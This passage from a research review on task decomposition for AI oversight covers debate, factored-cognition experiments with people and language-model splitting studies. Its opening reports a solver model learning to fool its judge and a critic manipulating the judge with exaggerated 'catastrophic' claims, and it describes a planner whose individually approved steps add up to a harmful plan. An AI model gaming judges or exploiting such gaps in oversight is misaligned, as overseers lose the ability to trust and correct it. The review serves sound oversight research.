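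Training with simpler debates has gone better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, one model solved competition mathematics problems, another criticised the solutions, and a third acted as judge. Without the critic, the solver learned to fool the judge. Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training with the judge alone and training on the correct answers. But the critic also tried to manipulate the judge, using capital letters and claims of "catastrophic" errors, and the researchers had to limit the length of its criticisms. In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate beat having one model argue unopposed only if the judge was above a certain level of ability.

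In the mathematics experiment, the judge read the entire debate, so the results say little about recursive splitting. None of these experiments measured ρ.

### Good parts, bad whole

A plan can be harmful even if every part is acceptable, unlike an obfuscated argument, which contains a false part. Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025), in *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, propose training a highly capable planning model to split tasks into subtasks that a human-level AI can solve and judge. The planner then combines the solutions. The approach assumes that the combined solution will reflect human values if the subtask solutions do, which they call part-to-complete generalisation.

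Their own example shows how this can fail. An AI has to book a restaurant that suits every guest, and has three well-behaved functions: ask a guest for their preferences, find a restaurant that everyone likes, and book a table. The functions work in that order, but the planner could also book a table at every restaurant that any guest mentions, and then look for one that everyone likes. If six guests each name three different restaurants, the planner would make 18 bookings, even though nobody who judged the functions separately would object to any of them.

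Mai and colleagues suggest limiting how the planner can combine the parts, for example by forbidding loops inside other loops. That would block the program in their example, but a planner could get the same result by collecting all the preferences in one list and then going through it once, booking a table each time. They also suggest that a human-level AI judge a summary of the complete plan, which helps only if the summary mentions the 18 bookings. They advise against making subtasks too simple, because simpler subtasks move more of the logic into the combining step, which the judge of the subtasks never sees.

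They also argue that a planner would find it hard to exploit loopholes, because every part has to pass its own check. But the restaurant plan passes all the checks. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, the rule that combines the subanswers is fixed beforehand, so a prover can't change it. How well this protects against loopholes depends on how good the rule is, and someone still has to write one for open-ended tasks.

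Mai and colleagues expect part-to-complete generalisation to hold to some extent, and say that only experiments can show how far. They propose testing it by having a non-expert give feedback on the parts of risky tasks that normally require an expert, but they report no results.

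## Experiments with human participants

A mathematical bound can show that a way of splitting a question must fail, but experiments are needed to learn how people cope with splits that could work. One small organisation, Ought, ran most of the human experiments on factored cognition. *Preface to the Sequence on Factored Cognition* (Harth, 2020) described it as the main group studying the subject, with at least five members.

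### Programming in relay

From September to November 2018, Ought had programmers solve problems in relay. The first player received a puzzle from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems, and had ten minutes to write notes and code. A second player, who had seen none of this work, then took over for ten minutes, and so on until someone found the right answer. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. One player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

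Ought's relay experiment had 98 sign-ups and 281 ten-minute attempts at 40 problems, about 47 hours of work. The players solved four problems. Each problem received about 70 minutes on average, which is often enough for one person to solve it, so working in relay was probably less efficient than working alone. Ought reached the same conclusion but never ran a controlled comparison. Fifteen problems had fewer than five attempts, so the players abandoned many of them early. Some players couldn't have solved these problems alone either, so it is hard to tell how many failures were due to splitting the work.

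Players made the most progress when the notes contained a next step that they could do without understanding everything else. One problem required a fast test for whether a number is prime. A player could write that test in ten minutes without knowing what it was for, because the rest of the program only had to give it a number and get back a yes or no.

Finding a bug was much harder to hand over, since it often requires understanding both the problem and the code. The longest chain had 41 players, who spent almost seven hours on one problem without fixing a mistake in a single line.

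Reading the notes also took time, and some players spent most of their turn catching up on a ten-page document. Communication complexity measures the bits that people exchange but not the time they need to understand them, which can fill a ten-minute turn. Players who got used to the format spent part of their turn restating the problem more simply or listing next steps for the next player.

### Patchwork and Mosaic

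Relay let players organise the work however they liked, but Ought built its other tools to test the recursive splitting used in amplification. It designed Patchwork, a command-line program, as the foundation for a web app with many users and some automation. Mosaic was a prototype of such an app, without the automation.

Patchwork's successor, Affable, stored each step a person took and reused it when the same situation recurred. Its developer tried it on the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language that can express any computation. After two small worked examples, the software could evaluate every later expression by itself. This supports the claim that a tree of simple steps can carry out any algorithm, but it is little evidence about questions in ordinary language, for which nobody has written down the steps.

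Ought held seven one-hour sessions using Mosaic, each with seven to ten participants from OpenAI and similar organisations. In all but one session, they answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test. Participants usually had 90 seconds for each piece of work. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours when split into pieces. The groups finished only a few, although Ought thought they could have solved many or all of them with more time. It judged factored cognition to be "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

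The time limit made participants frantic, so Ought became more interested in limiting how much text could go into and out of each piece of work, for example to 400 characters, or 3,200 bits at eight bits per character. Communication complexity studies this kind of limit, but nobody worked out how many bits the SAT questions needed.

Ought also introduced "oracles", participants with the full context and unlimited time. They answered subquestions that seemed certain to be decomposable, so that the other participants could work on the doubtful ones. Someone was therefore already guessing how well each subquestion would decompose, but Ought doesn't report how often those guesses were right.

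### Judging arguments one step at a time

In its next experiment, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) had people judge answers instead of producing them. Ought tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can jointly tell whether its conclusion is true.

1. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, having at least 90% confidence either that the claim was true or that it was false. One example is that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations.
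2. The expert argued for the claim, even if it was false, by writing subclaims and supporting each with quotes from the review.
3. A second expert picked out quotes that undermined the argument.
4. Some judges saw the main claim, the subclaims and the rebuttal quotes, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with quotes for and against it, and estimated how likely that subclaim was.
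5. At least four judges assessed each step. Ought combined their estimates and accepted the claim only if every step scored above a threshold.

Judges of a subclaim saw up to 200 characters each of supporting quotes and rebuttals. Nobody who judged a step saw the whole review, which could be up to 5,000 characters long.

Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 arguments, 24 of them for true claims. For comparison, it also showed some judges only the claim and others the claim with quotes but no subclaims.

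| What each judge saw | Claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 | 2 | 55% |
| The claim and quotes | 11 | 9 | 65% |
| One step of an argument with subclaims | 11 | 10 | 69% |

Judges accepted only one false claim, but they also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. They still did better than if they had rejected every claim, which would have been right about half the time, so they could recognise some bad arguments from fragments.

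Ought chose the thresholds after seeing the results, separately for each row, which inflates the accuracy figures. People who saw only the claim guessed correctly for 20 of 51 claims, yet the chosen threshold gave them an accuracy of 55%. With another plausible setting, accuracy on the arguments with subclaims fell from 69% to 55%. Ought also couldn't establish that adding subclaims improved on quotes alone, so the experiment provides little evidence that deeper trees help.

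The expert's verdict counted as the right answer, so a reader with the whole review scored 100% by definition. Measured against that score, the decomposition loss was between 31 and 45 percentage points for these two settings. The true loss may be smaller, since ordinary judges might sometimes have disagreed with the expert even after reading the whole review.

Part of the loss probably comes from requiring every step to pass. This is the least stable way to combine answers, because a single mistaken judgment can reject a sound argument. If judges had an independent 80% chance of accepting each sound step, only 41% of true claims with four-step arguments would have passed. The actual figure was 42%, for arguments averaging 4.2 steps.

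Ought then read through the errors at an intermediate setting, where nine false claims were accepted and twelve true ones rejected. In eight of the nine false acceptances, judges had overlooked that key evidence was missing. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", which sounds like teenagers. Other parts of the review suggested that they were adults (one had graduated from college, for example), but no 200-character quote made this clear. The second expert could only quote from the review, so they could not point out that evidence was missing.

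Half of the false rejections involved ambiguous or indirect evidence. One review praised a film by describing scene after scene of everyday rudeness that its heroine endures. The paragraph was positive, though no single sentence revealed much about the film's quality. This resembles synergy, but it could also be many weak clues adding up, which an aggregator could handle by combining probabilities. The experiment wasn't designed to distinguish between these two explanations.

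The sample of claims also favoured decomposition. Ought employees wrote most of the material, knew the purpose of the experiment and were instructed to choose claims that suited arguments with subclaims. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and arguments contributed substantially to eight of the twelve false rejections.

### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that the relay result was predictable from ordinary working life. For example, a business owner knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer knows contract law. Wentworth expects the two to write a worse contract than an owner who is also an expert in contracts. Product designers and software engineers have the same problem when they work together. Solving it would be worth a lot of money, yet businesses have found no general solution.

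Wentworth agrees that some work splits well, such as work on production lines. But if an overseer relies on decomposition for everything, one subproblem that people can't split without missing something crucial may ruin the result. Replacing office workers with well-meaning copies of one person, as in HCH, wouldn't be enough to fix coordination, because in Wentworth's view most people in real bureaucracies already mean well and still struggle to coordinate. In a very large tree, the messages that reach the top may also be the most persuasive rather than the most accurate.

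Defenders of amplification reply that economists usually explain the inefficiencies of firms by the conflicting interests of the people in them, and copies of one model might not have such conflicts. Wentworth answers that start-ups of about 20 people whose members share the same goals still have many coordination problems. Defenders also reply that developers could work out an elaborate procedure once and have every copy of a model follow it, while a company has to train each employee. Wentworth finds this more convincing, but thinks that researchers should then test such procedures on people.

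Another reply is that the trees in these experiments were tiny. A relay problem had about seven turns on average, whereas 100 rounds of amplification with two subquestions each would approximate a tree of 2^100 answerers. But Wentworth points out that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, so this reply needs an explanation of why much larger trees would do better. A further reply is that the participants had little practice. Ought noticed that players needed several attempts before they understood how to help the next person, and most of the relay players never worked as a stable team.

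The experiments weren't designed to refute factored cognition. Ought called its early ones exploratory and chose hard tasks on which success would have been impressive, so failure is weaker evidence against the approach. At least one supporter of amplification had predicted that ten-minute turns would be far too short for a hard Project Euler problem, and the result gave that person little reason to change their mind.

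These replies weaken the experiments as evidence against decomposition, but they provide no evidence for it. The contract example is also weaker than it looks, because it compares a pair of people with one person who has both kinds of expertise. Amplification only requires several copies working together to do better than one copy, and a business owner with a lawyer presumably writes better contracts than one without. But oversight may require more than that if the AI system under review has all the expertise itself and could exploit whatever the pair misses.

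### Fixed workflows in crowd work

Businesses have also split work among strangers online, usually with a workflow that specifies each small task and where its output goes. Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018), in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, argue that such workflows constrain complex work.

A workflow is in effect a dependency graph that someone draws before the work begins. This works for labelling photographs. But suppose several people are writing an encyclopedia article, and the one collecting sources discovers that two planned sections are about the same event. The outline then has to change, and so do the tasks of people who have already started writing. A measure computed from the original graph would have missed this dependency.

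A more flexible approach lets the structure change during the work. In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues describe teams of paid experts who do linked tasks in engineering and design, while software manages the handovers and can alter the team's structure. In amplification, the human expert who writes subquestions one at a time has some of this flexibility, but those who answer the subquestions usually can't tell the expert that the question itself needs to change unless their answers have room to say so.

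### Sending the uncertain parts to people

Two studies from 2026 had an AI model split questions and give people the parts it was unsure of. The overall results were mixed, but those for individual questions show more clearly which splits worked.

Xu and colleagues read the questions after scoring them. The factual questions that people got right with this method needed several separate lookups, such as finding a politician who joined a certain council in the year of some other event. People looked up each fact, and the model combined them. Accuracy was 55%, compared with 45% for people without help and 30% for the model alone. However, the gain over unaided people is only two questions out of 20.

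On graduate-level science questions, the method got one of 12 right. That question was about a chemical synthesis with sequential steps. The other 11 required combining several constraints at once, such as a molecule's symmetry and its spectrum. On some of them, the model answered every subtask confidently, asked no one for help and still reached the wrong conclusion.

The logic puzzles failed in a similar way. The model translated each character's statement into formal logic with complete confidence, but sometimes created no subtask for working out which statements could be true together. This is like answering question (c), whether a firm can honour all 20 contracts, by delegating the easy reading and leaving the hard part to the aggregator. Accuracy fell to zero on all three sets of deception-detection questions, where the subtasks left out the question of deception itself.

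Xu and colleagues conclude that delegation helps when a task breaks into independent problems, and hurts when people have to consider everything together or lack the expertise. This is roughly what the measures of dependence would predict. However, the researchers arrived at this explanation after seeing which questions had failed, and each group of questions was small. The science result has another possible cause. The interface always listed the right answer first, and people chose the first option 38% of the time on these questions, compared with 21% on other multiple-choice questions, so the unaided score of 50% may have been too high.

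Shi and colleagues tested a revised method on a larger scale, with 416 raters and 3,957 questions related to AI safety. The model answered each subtask several times and used the agreement among its answers as a measure of confidence. It showed raters the confident answers as editable suggestions and left the other subtasks blank. It then either split the unresolved parts further or combined everything into a final answer for the rater to review.

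The method made raters worse at catching the model's errors, as described earlier, and also worse at catching unsafe behaviour. In a set of detailed plans by AI agents, unaided groups of raters recognised 89.7% of the unsafe plans, while groups using the method recognised 84.9%. The groups using the method were better at approving safe plans. Overall differences between conditions were small enough for ordinary mistakes to affect the results. On one dataset, most of the method's apparent advantage arose because the software initially discarded 25.8% of unaided answers for their formatting but almost none of the assisted ones.

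Shi and colleagues also tried choosing between the finished human and AI answers. On 13.2% of all questions, unaided groups of raters were right and Gemini, the model used for splitting, was wrong, so choosing perfectly between them would have raised accuracy to 76.6%. In practice, the best selection rule for each of 260 combinations of dataset, model and settings did on average 0.3 points worse than always using the better source. Raters who had used the splitting method were more confident, so the rules chose their answers more often, without any gain in accuracy.

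In both studies, the model's confidence determined which subtasks went to people. Confidence in a subtask doesn't measure how much that subtask depends on the others. For example, a model can translate every clue of a puzzle correctly, with justified confidence in each one, and still be unable to work out how the clues fit together.

### Predicting from the question alone

Of these studies, a further test by Shi and colleagues came closest to making a prediction. They turned the patterns from Xu and colleagues' earlier study into written rules, such as sending technical calculations to the AI and signs of emotional manipulation to people. A language model, GPT-5.4-mini, then assigned each question to people or the AI before seeing any answers.

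On average, following the rules was 1.1 points less accurate than always using the AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rules raised accuracy by 4.6 points on a set of questions about lying and lowered it by 6.9 points on questions about cultural knowledge, so patterns that seemed clear in one set of questions did not reliably hold in another. But the rules predicted whether a person or the AI would do better on a whole question, not whether splitting the question would help.

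None of the studies measured how much the subquestions depended on one another before people started work. Ought didn't draw dependency graphs for the Project Euler problems or estimate how much text a judge would need for each film claim. Hidden-profile experiments, in which psychologists give group members different facts to pool, fix in advance who knows what, but they don't measure dependence either. Without such a measurement, researchers have nothing to compare the outcomes with, and they can always blame a failed split on dependence afterwards.

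Some of this could still be done with existing data, since Ought published the arguments and judgments from its film-review experiment. Researchers could first count, without looking at the judgments, how many separate passages of each review bear on the claim, and then test whether that number predicts the judges' errors. With 49 arguments, they could detect only a fairly strong relationship.

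## Experiments in which language models split the question

Researchers can measure decomposition loss more directly with language models than with people. A model can answer a question whole and in pieces with no memory of its first attempt, and it can work through far more pieces than any group of volunteers. In most of these experiments, a model or a researcher splits the question but not the evidence, so each answerer either sees all the documents or needs none.

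### What an isolated answerer misses

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), an early large experiment, did divide the evidence, because GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens at once and the books averaged over 100,000 words. The researchers cut each book into passages by a fixed rule. GPT-3 summarised each passage, then summarised groups of summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. For later passages, its input also included as many earlier summaries as would fit. People judged each summary only against the text it was made from, so they didn't have to read the whole book, which would have cost over 50 times as much per training example.

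For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote a summary and rated the other summaries out of 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, but the average was well below that of the human summaries. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than the summaries at any single step, because errors add up across levels. If the model leaves out a clue at the lowest level, raters at higher levels can't notice, because the text they compare against is already missing it.

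Splitting the text caused some errors. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The model saw only that passage and reported a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. Mystery novels pose a harder problem, because a detail in chapter 3 may become important only in chapter 30. The model summarising chapter 3 is like the party who speaks first in the INDEX problem without knowing which entry the other party needs. Wu and colleagues also describe resentment that builds up through details too minor for a chapter summary to mention.

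Two years later, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, measured the effect of isolation more precisely. They gave a model closely related to Claude 1.3 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether Scooby Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. The model answered in four ways:

- directly, after seeing some worked examples
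- after writing out its reasoning step by step, known as chain of thought
- after writing and answering subquestions, all in one context
- after answering each subquestion in a separate context that didn't contain the original question

They also tested whether the written reasoning was faithful, meaning that it reflected how the model reached its answer. A supervisor who reads the steps learns little if the answer didn't depend on them.

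| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by an added mistake | Answers changed by cutting the reasoning short | Effect of misleading cues on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 79.7% | – | – | −10.5 points |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 10.8% | −11.3 points |
| Subquestions, one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 11.7% | −16.0 points |
| Subquestions, separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 20.5% | −3.6 points |

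The last two rows show that isolation lowered accuracy by 3.8 points. One reason is that the model sometimes wrote subquestions that made no sense on their own, then repeated them instead of rewording them. The split system was 2.1 points more accurate than a single model answering directly, but 4.2 points less accurate than a single model using chain of thought.

In return, answering the subquestions in separate contexts made the reasoning more faithful on all three tests. One misleading cue was a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. A model asked only how big a kangaroo's pouch is doesn't see that suggestion. The model still saw it when combining the subanswers, so accuracy fell by 9.2 points, compared with 21.3 for chain of thought. Because a more faithful answer depends more on the steps, a mistake in one step is also more likely to change it, as happened in a third of cases with separate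 contexts.

These questions rely on general knowledge, which every copy of the model has. The isolated answerers couldn't see the original question but had all the same evidence, so the loss from isolation could be much larger when each answerer holds different documents.

### Why counting steps is misleading

Researchers often describe a question by its number of "hops", the facts a reader has to find one after another. This number doesn't reliably measure how much the subquestions depend on each other, because a question that looks like a chain may have a shortcut.

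Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) studied HotpotQA, a set of questions written to require two paragraphs, in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*. Each question comes with those two paragraphs and eight irrelevant ones. One question asks for the former name of the animal protected by a nature reserve in the Congo. The reader is meant to learn from one paragraph that the animal is the bonobo, and from another that it used to be called the pygmy chimpanzee. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can skip the first step.

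Min and colleagues built a model that reads each paragraph separately and cannot combine them. It scored 67 on F1, a 0-to-100 measure of how closely the words of an answer match the correct one. This was close to the scores of the best systems at the time. People who were missing one of the two paragraphs they needed scored 82, compared with 87 for people who had both. In a sample of 100 questions of this type, only 27 needed both steps. In 35, the irrelevant paragraphs were too easy to rule out, and in 26, part of the question was redundant.

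The 35 questions with weak alternatives might become true two-step questions if the other paragraphs described animals too. Judging dependence therefore requires looking at the evidence as well as the question's wording. Replacing the irrelevant paragraphs with more confusing ones cut the model's score to 47, but retraining the model on such paragraphs raised the score to 60.

In *MuSiQue*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built a question set designed to prevent shortcuts. They represented each question as a dependency graph of two to four subquestions and tested the edges. For example, "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" splits into "Who was the first President of Namibia?" and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" To test the edge between these two, the researchers removed "Sam Nujoma" from the second subquestion and had trained models try to answer it from ten paragraphs.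 If the models could still answer it, the second subquestion didn't depend on the first.

Only 26.5% of the later subquestions passed this test, so most apparent dependencies weren't real. On the finished set, a model limited to one paragraph scored 32, compared with 65 on HotpotQA. Without the edge test, it would have scored 59. An overseer could test edges the same way, but only with subquestions whose right answers someone already knows.

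Shortcuts distort results most on questions with many steps, because errors build up when a model works through each step but not when it jumps straight to the last one.

When the steps really depend on each other, the number of steps does affect how well a system scores if it answers them one at a time. The best such system in the MuSiQue experiments scored 58 on two-step questions, 48 on three-step questions and 28 on four-step questions. A model that read the whole question at once scored about 42 at every length, so splitting seemed to help with short chains and hurt with long ones. However, the two systems used different methods to read the paragraphs. With the same method, the stepwise system scored 2.5 points higher than the whole-question system on one set of questions and 3.3 points lower on another. Giving the stepwise system the correct subquestions raised its score by 9.4 points,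 so finding the right split was much of its difficulty.

### What has to pass from step to step

A split can also fail when every subquestion is answered correctly. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Compositional Self-Improvement* with a training method similar to amplification. A small model solved pieces of a problem, a fixed rule combined the results, and the model then trained on the combined answers.

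One task was addition. To add 1160 and 2245, the model added 11 and 22 to get 33, and 60 and 45 to get 105. The rule wrote these side by side as 33105 instead of 3405, because it ignored the carry from the right-hand block, which is a single bit. Another task was to find the longest run of repeated symbols. The longest run has four symbols in 01111 and two in 11200, but joining the strings creates a run of six. To account for this, the answerers would also have to report the runs at the ends of their strings, which takes only a few more bits. Both questions split well if the answerers send this extra information, which a person might not think to ask for at first.

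Shin and colleagues prove a simple condition for when combined answers are more accurate than direct ones. Let ε be the share of problems with at least one wrong subanswer, and ξ the share in which the rule would fail even with correct subanswers. Combining is better whenever

ε + ξ < error rate of direct answers.

The two kinds of error need different remedies, because a better model reduces ε but leaves ξ unchanged. In a task about finding routes through connected rooms, where the rule was always valid, models that initially solved 99.4% of single rooms reached an average of 80.9% on 2 to 13 rooms, while those that began at 79.9% reached only 19.4%.

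On MuSiQue, a model answered the known subquestions in order, putting each answer into the next subquestion. In the first round, the resulting answers were right 45% of the time for a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model and 65% of the time for a 9-billion-parameter one. Training the models on these answers improved their direct answers to whole questions, while training them on their own direct answers made little difference.

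*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest chain of steps in this literature. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, and a single illegal or misplaced move ruins it.

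MAKER worked as follows:

1. An agent received the positions of the disks, the previous move and a written procedure for choosing the next one.
2. It returned one move and the resulting positions. The system discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, since these often contained mistakes.
3. Other copies of the same model, GPT-4.1-mini, answered the same step until one answer was three votes ahead of every other.
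4. The winning positions went to the agents handling the next move.

If each reply is right with probability p, errors are independent and every wrong reply is the same, the chance of getting all s steps right with a lead of k votes is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)^(−s).

If each reply is correct with probability p = 99.9%, using a single reply per step would almost certainly produce an error somewhere in a million steps. Requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes gives a 35% chance of completing every step correctly, and requiring a lead of three gives 99.9%. Voting works best on small steps, because two agents rarely produce the same complete sequence when the sequence is long. The paper's formula implies that, at the same error rate, agents that each made 10,000 moves would cost over 10,000 times as much as agents that each made one.

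MAKER finished without an error. Individual copies of the model did make errors, and these were mostly independent, but one step needed 18 votes because several copies misread which disk was on top of a peg. If most copies make the same mistake, voting selects the wrong answer.

This task splits well because each agent has very little to hand over, although its depth alone would suggest that it splits badly. Its dependency graph is a chain more than a million steps long, with no width. The disks on a peg are always in order of size, so the position is fully described by which of three pegs each disk is on. There are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible positions, so recording one takes 32 bits. One more bit records whether the smallest disk has just moved, and nothing else about the earlier moves matters. By contrast, programmers in Ought's relay experiment sometimes had to read ten pages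 of notes. A very long chain can therefore split well if each step needs only a short message from the one before, but if the steps need more than that, even a short chain can split badly. PlanCraft, for example, is also a sequential task, but it splits badly.

The mathematical model in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* captures part of this difference. Each new agent starts with the task statement and a fixed-length summary, and writing that summary uses some of the previous agent's thinking budget. If the summary had to grow at every step, a new agent's context would soon be as full as the previous agent's.

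MAKER's success also depended on the researchers, who decided what counted as a step, wrote the procedure into every prompt and specified what each step should pass to the next. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the puzzle, but they chose it to test whether models can carry out a known plan. They list finding the plan as future work. In a smaller test, GPT-4.1-mini split multiplication problems by itself and voted on both the splits and the answers. With enough votes, it solved all the five-digit problems and about 95% of the six-digit ones.

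### Parts that a program can take over

Some subquestions don't need a language model. Gowda (2026), in *Decompose, Don't Expand*, studied software that edits 3D scenes from plain-language requests. If someone asks for the chair legs to be blue, for example, the system has to work out which objects the request refers to, which operation to use and what value to give it. At first, nine models handled the whole request. Gowda then had ordinary software identify the objects and usually the operation, leaving the models to fill in the rest.

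After the split, the smallest model, which has 0.5 billion parameters, raised its score for identifying the right objects from 5% to 91%, or from about 1 to 20 of 22 test requests. Eight of the nine models scored 91%, because the software now did this part. The result is evidence that the task contains a part that a program can solve, but not that a small model can solve it once someone has split the task. The split did help the small model produce readable commands. Before it, 51 of the model's 88 results contained no readable command, and afterwards every result contained one.

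Splitting helped the strongest models much less. Claude Fable 5.1's overall score rose from 89% to 90%. Before the split, it chose the right operation every time, but the software chose the right one only 86% of the time, so the split made the system worse at this part.

Labelling, or naming an unlabelled object from a description, didn't decompose. The smallest model got 67% right both before and after the change, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 got 100%. There were only nine test cases, but the result points to a more general limit. The software could look up objects only because a person had already named them. An overseer with unlabelled material would need someone to label it first, and model ability still matters for that step.

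### Was the single answerer given the same resources?

To measure decomposition loss fairly, researchers should give the single answerer the whole context and as much computation as the split system. None of these studies did both for the main task.

| Study | Whole-task comparison | Difference in resources |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | None | – |
| Radhakrishnan and colleagues | Same model and questions | Separate contexts needed more calls |
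| Trivedi and colleagues | Same reading models | The stepwise system also had a model trained to split questions |
| Shin and colleagues | Same model, problems and training schedule | Combined answers needed several calls, direct answers one |
| Meyerson and colleagues | Earlier results and estimated error rates for the main puzzle | The split system could vote on every move |
| Gowda | Same model and requests | The split system had extra software, but the small model wrote far less text |

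The split system usually used more computation, which may partly explain its gains. That makes the drop in accuracy from isolation in Radhakrishnan and colleagues' experiment more convincing, since using separate contexts was less accurate than chain of thought despite taking more calls.

In several studies, the researchers also supplied a good split. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) used hand-checked decompositions so that bad ones wouldn't distort its comparisons. This is a sensible way to test how well a good split works, but it doesn't measure the errors a model makes when it has to find the split itself or decide whether to split at all.

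Shin and colleagues came closest to counting tokens equally in a further experiment on writing Python programs, where they included every token used to create combined answers and to train the models. A model trained briefly on combined answers and then by trial and error reached 55.6% accuracy with half the token budget. A model trained by trial and error alone reached 54.3% with the full budget. But this comparison is about the tokens used in training, and both models answered the test questions without splitting them.

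## Experiments in which the context is split among language models

When the material is too long for one reader, an overseer has to divide the documents as well as the question. An answerer may then lack information that only another answerer has read, and rewording the subquestion cannot supply it. Several experiments with language models set up this situation, and some also give all the material to a single model, so we can calculate the decomposition loss.

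### Where the loss comes from

In *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) cut texts of about 128,000 tokens into chunks of equal length. A planner model wrote the instructions, a worker model read each chunk and reported on it, and a manager model combined the reports.

To separate the possible causes of failure, the paper compares four scores on the same question:

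1. the score of the correct answer
2. the best score that any available aggregator could reach from the best possible reports, given a fixed format and length for reports
3. the score of the actual aggregator if it received those best possible reports
4. the score of the actual aggregator with the reports that the workers really wrote

Suppose these are 100, 80, 72 and 54. The middle scores cancel when we multiply the three ratios:

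54/100 = (80/100) × (72/80) × (54/72).

Taking the negative logarithm of both sides turns the product into a sum:

total loss = task loss + aggregator loss + model loss.

With natural logarithms, this is 0.62 = 0.22 + 0.11 + 0.29. Task loss comes from the split, because even a perfect aggregator can't recover information that doesn't fit in the reports. Aggregator loss comes from combining good reports badly, and model loss comes from the workers' mistakes.

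The identity holds for any four positive scores, so no experiment could refute it. It is useful because the losses it separates have different remedies, as do the two kinds of error that Shin and colleagues distinguish. An overseer can reduce the task loss only by changing the chunks or what the workers are allowed to report.

The total loss here is measured against a correct answer, whereas decomposition loss is measured against one reader with the whole text. That reader has no task loss or aggregator loss but tends to make more mistakes as the text gets longer. Splitting the text helps when the three losses together are smaller than the single reader's loss.

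Xu, Zhu and colleagues prove that splitting the context works better than using a single reader beyond some length, if the single reader's loss grows faster than linearly with length and the split system's loss doesn't. This follows almost directly from the assumptions, which also limit how fast the task loss can grow. Both systems could still do badly, because the score shrinks exponentially when log loss grows linearly with length.

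The first assumption fits some of their data. When the text doubled from 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy at looking up a value fell from 91% to 15%, so its log loss grew about twentyfold. But GPT-4o's accuracy at finding a number in a list fell from 54% to 33%, and its log loss slightly less than doubled.

The paper distinguishes three regimes. If every loss is small, splitting the text makes little difference. If the task loss dominates, the split system stays below the best achievable score however good its models are, which the paper calls the "silo effect". If the model loss dominates ("brain fog"), splitting should help.

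### Six tasks on long texts

The six tasks were looking up the value that belongs to a key, finding a number by its rank in a list (such as the second-smallest), answering open questions, answering multiple-choice questions, summarising, and naming a character whose name is masked in a script. The table gives scores out of 100 for two models. The scores for split contexts are ranges over chunk sizes from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens.

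| Task | GPT-4o mini, whole text | GPT-4o mini, split | Llama 70B, whole text | Llama 70B, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value lookup | 60 | 98–100 | 15 | 91–100 |
| Finding a number | 11 | 45–55 | 9 | 39–57 |
| Open questions | 23 | 22–42 | 56 | 41–63 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 31 | 33–48 | 23 | 15–46 |
| Summaries | 13 | 8–15 | 19 | 16–28 |
| Masked character | 19 | 12–18 | 18 | 4–17 |

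Chunk size barely affected key-value lookup, so the paper places it in the first regime. That is right for GPT-4o, which found every value when given the whole text, but wrong for Llama, which gained at least 76 points from splitting. The regime therefore depends on the model as well as the task, and a task in the third regime for one model can be in the first for a stronger model.

Splitting improved number-finding a great deal at every chunk size. For the questions and summaries, the gains depended on the chunk size, and a poorly chosen size could give worse results than not splitting. The top of each range is somewhat inflated because it is the best of up to seven results.

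GPT-4o scored 33 on number-finding when given the whole list, lower than the weaker GPT-4o mini scored at any chunk size. The workers together read the same text once, so their higher scores can't come from reading more. This is encouraging for oversight because a group of weaker models can sometimes beat a stronger one. However, all of these models date from 2024, and splitting would help less with a newer model that makes fewer mistakes on long texts.

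Success in the number task also depends on what the workers report. Suppose one chunk contains 3, 4 and 9 and another contains 7, 8 and 10. If each worker reports only its smallest number, the manager receives 3 and 7 and can't know that the second-smallest number overall is 4. The planner solved this by asking each worker for its two smallest numbers. Xu, Zhu and colleagues count the gain from such instructions as a reduction in aggregator loss. But by their definitions, at least part of the gain is a reduction in task loss, because no aggregator could find the 4 from reports of only 3 and 7.

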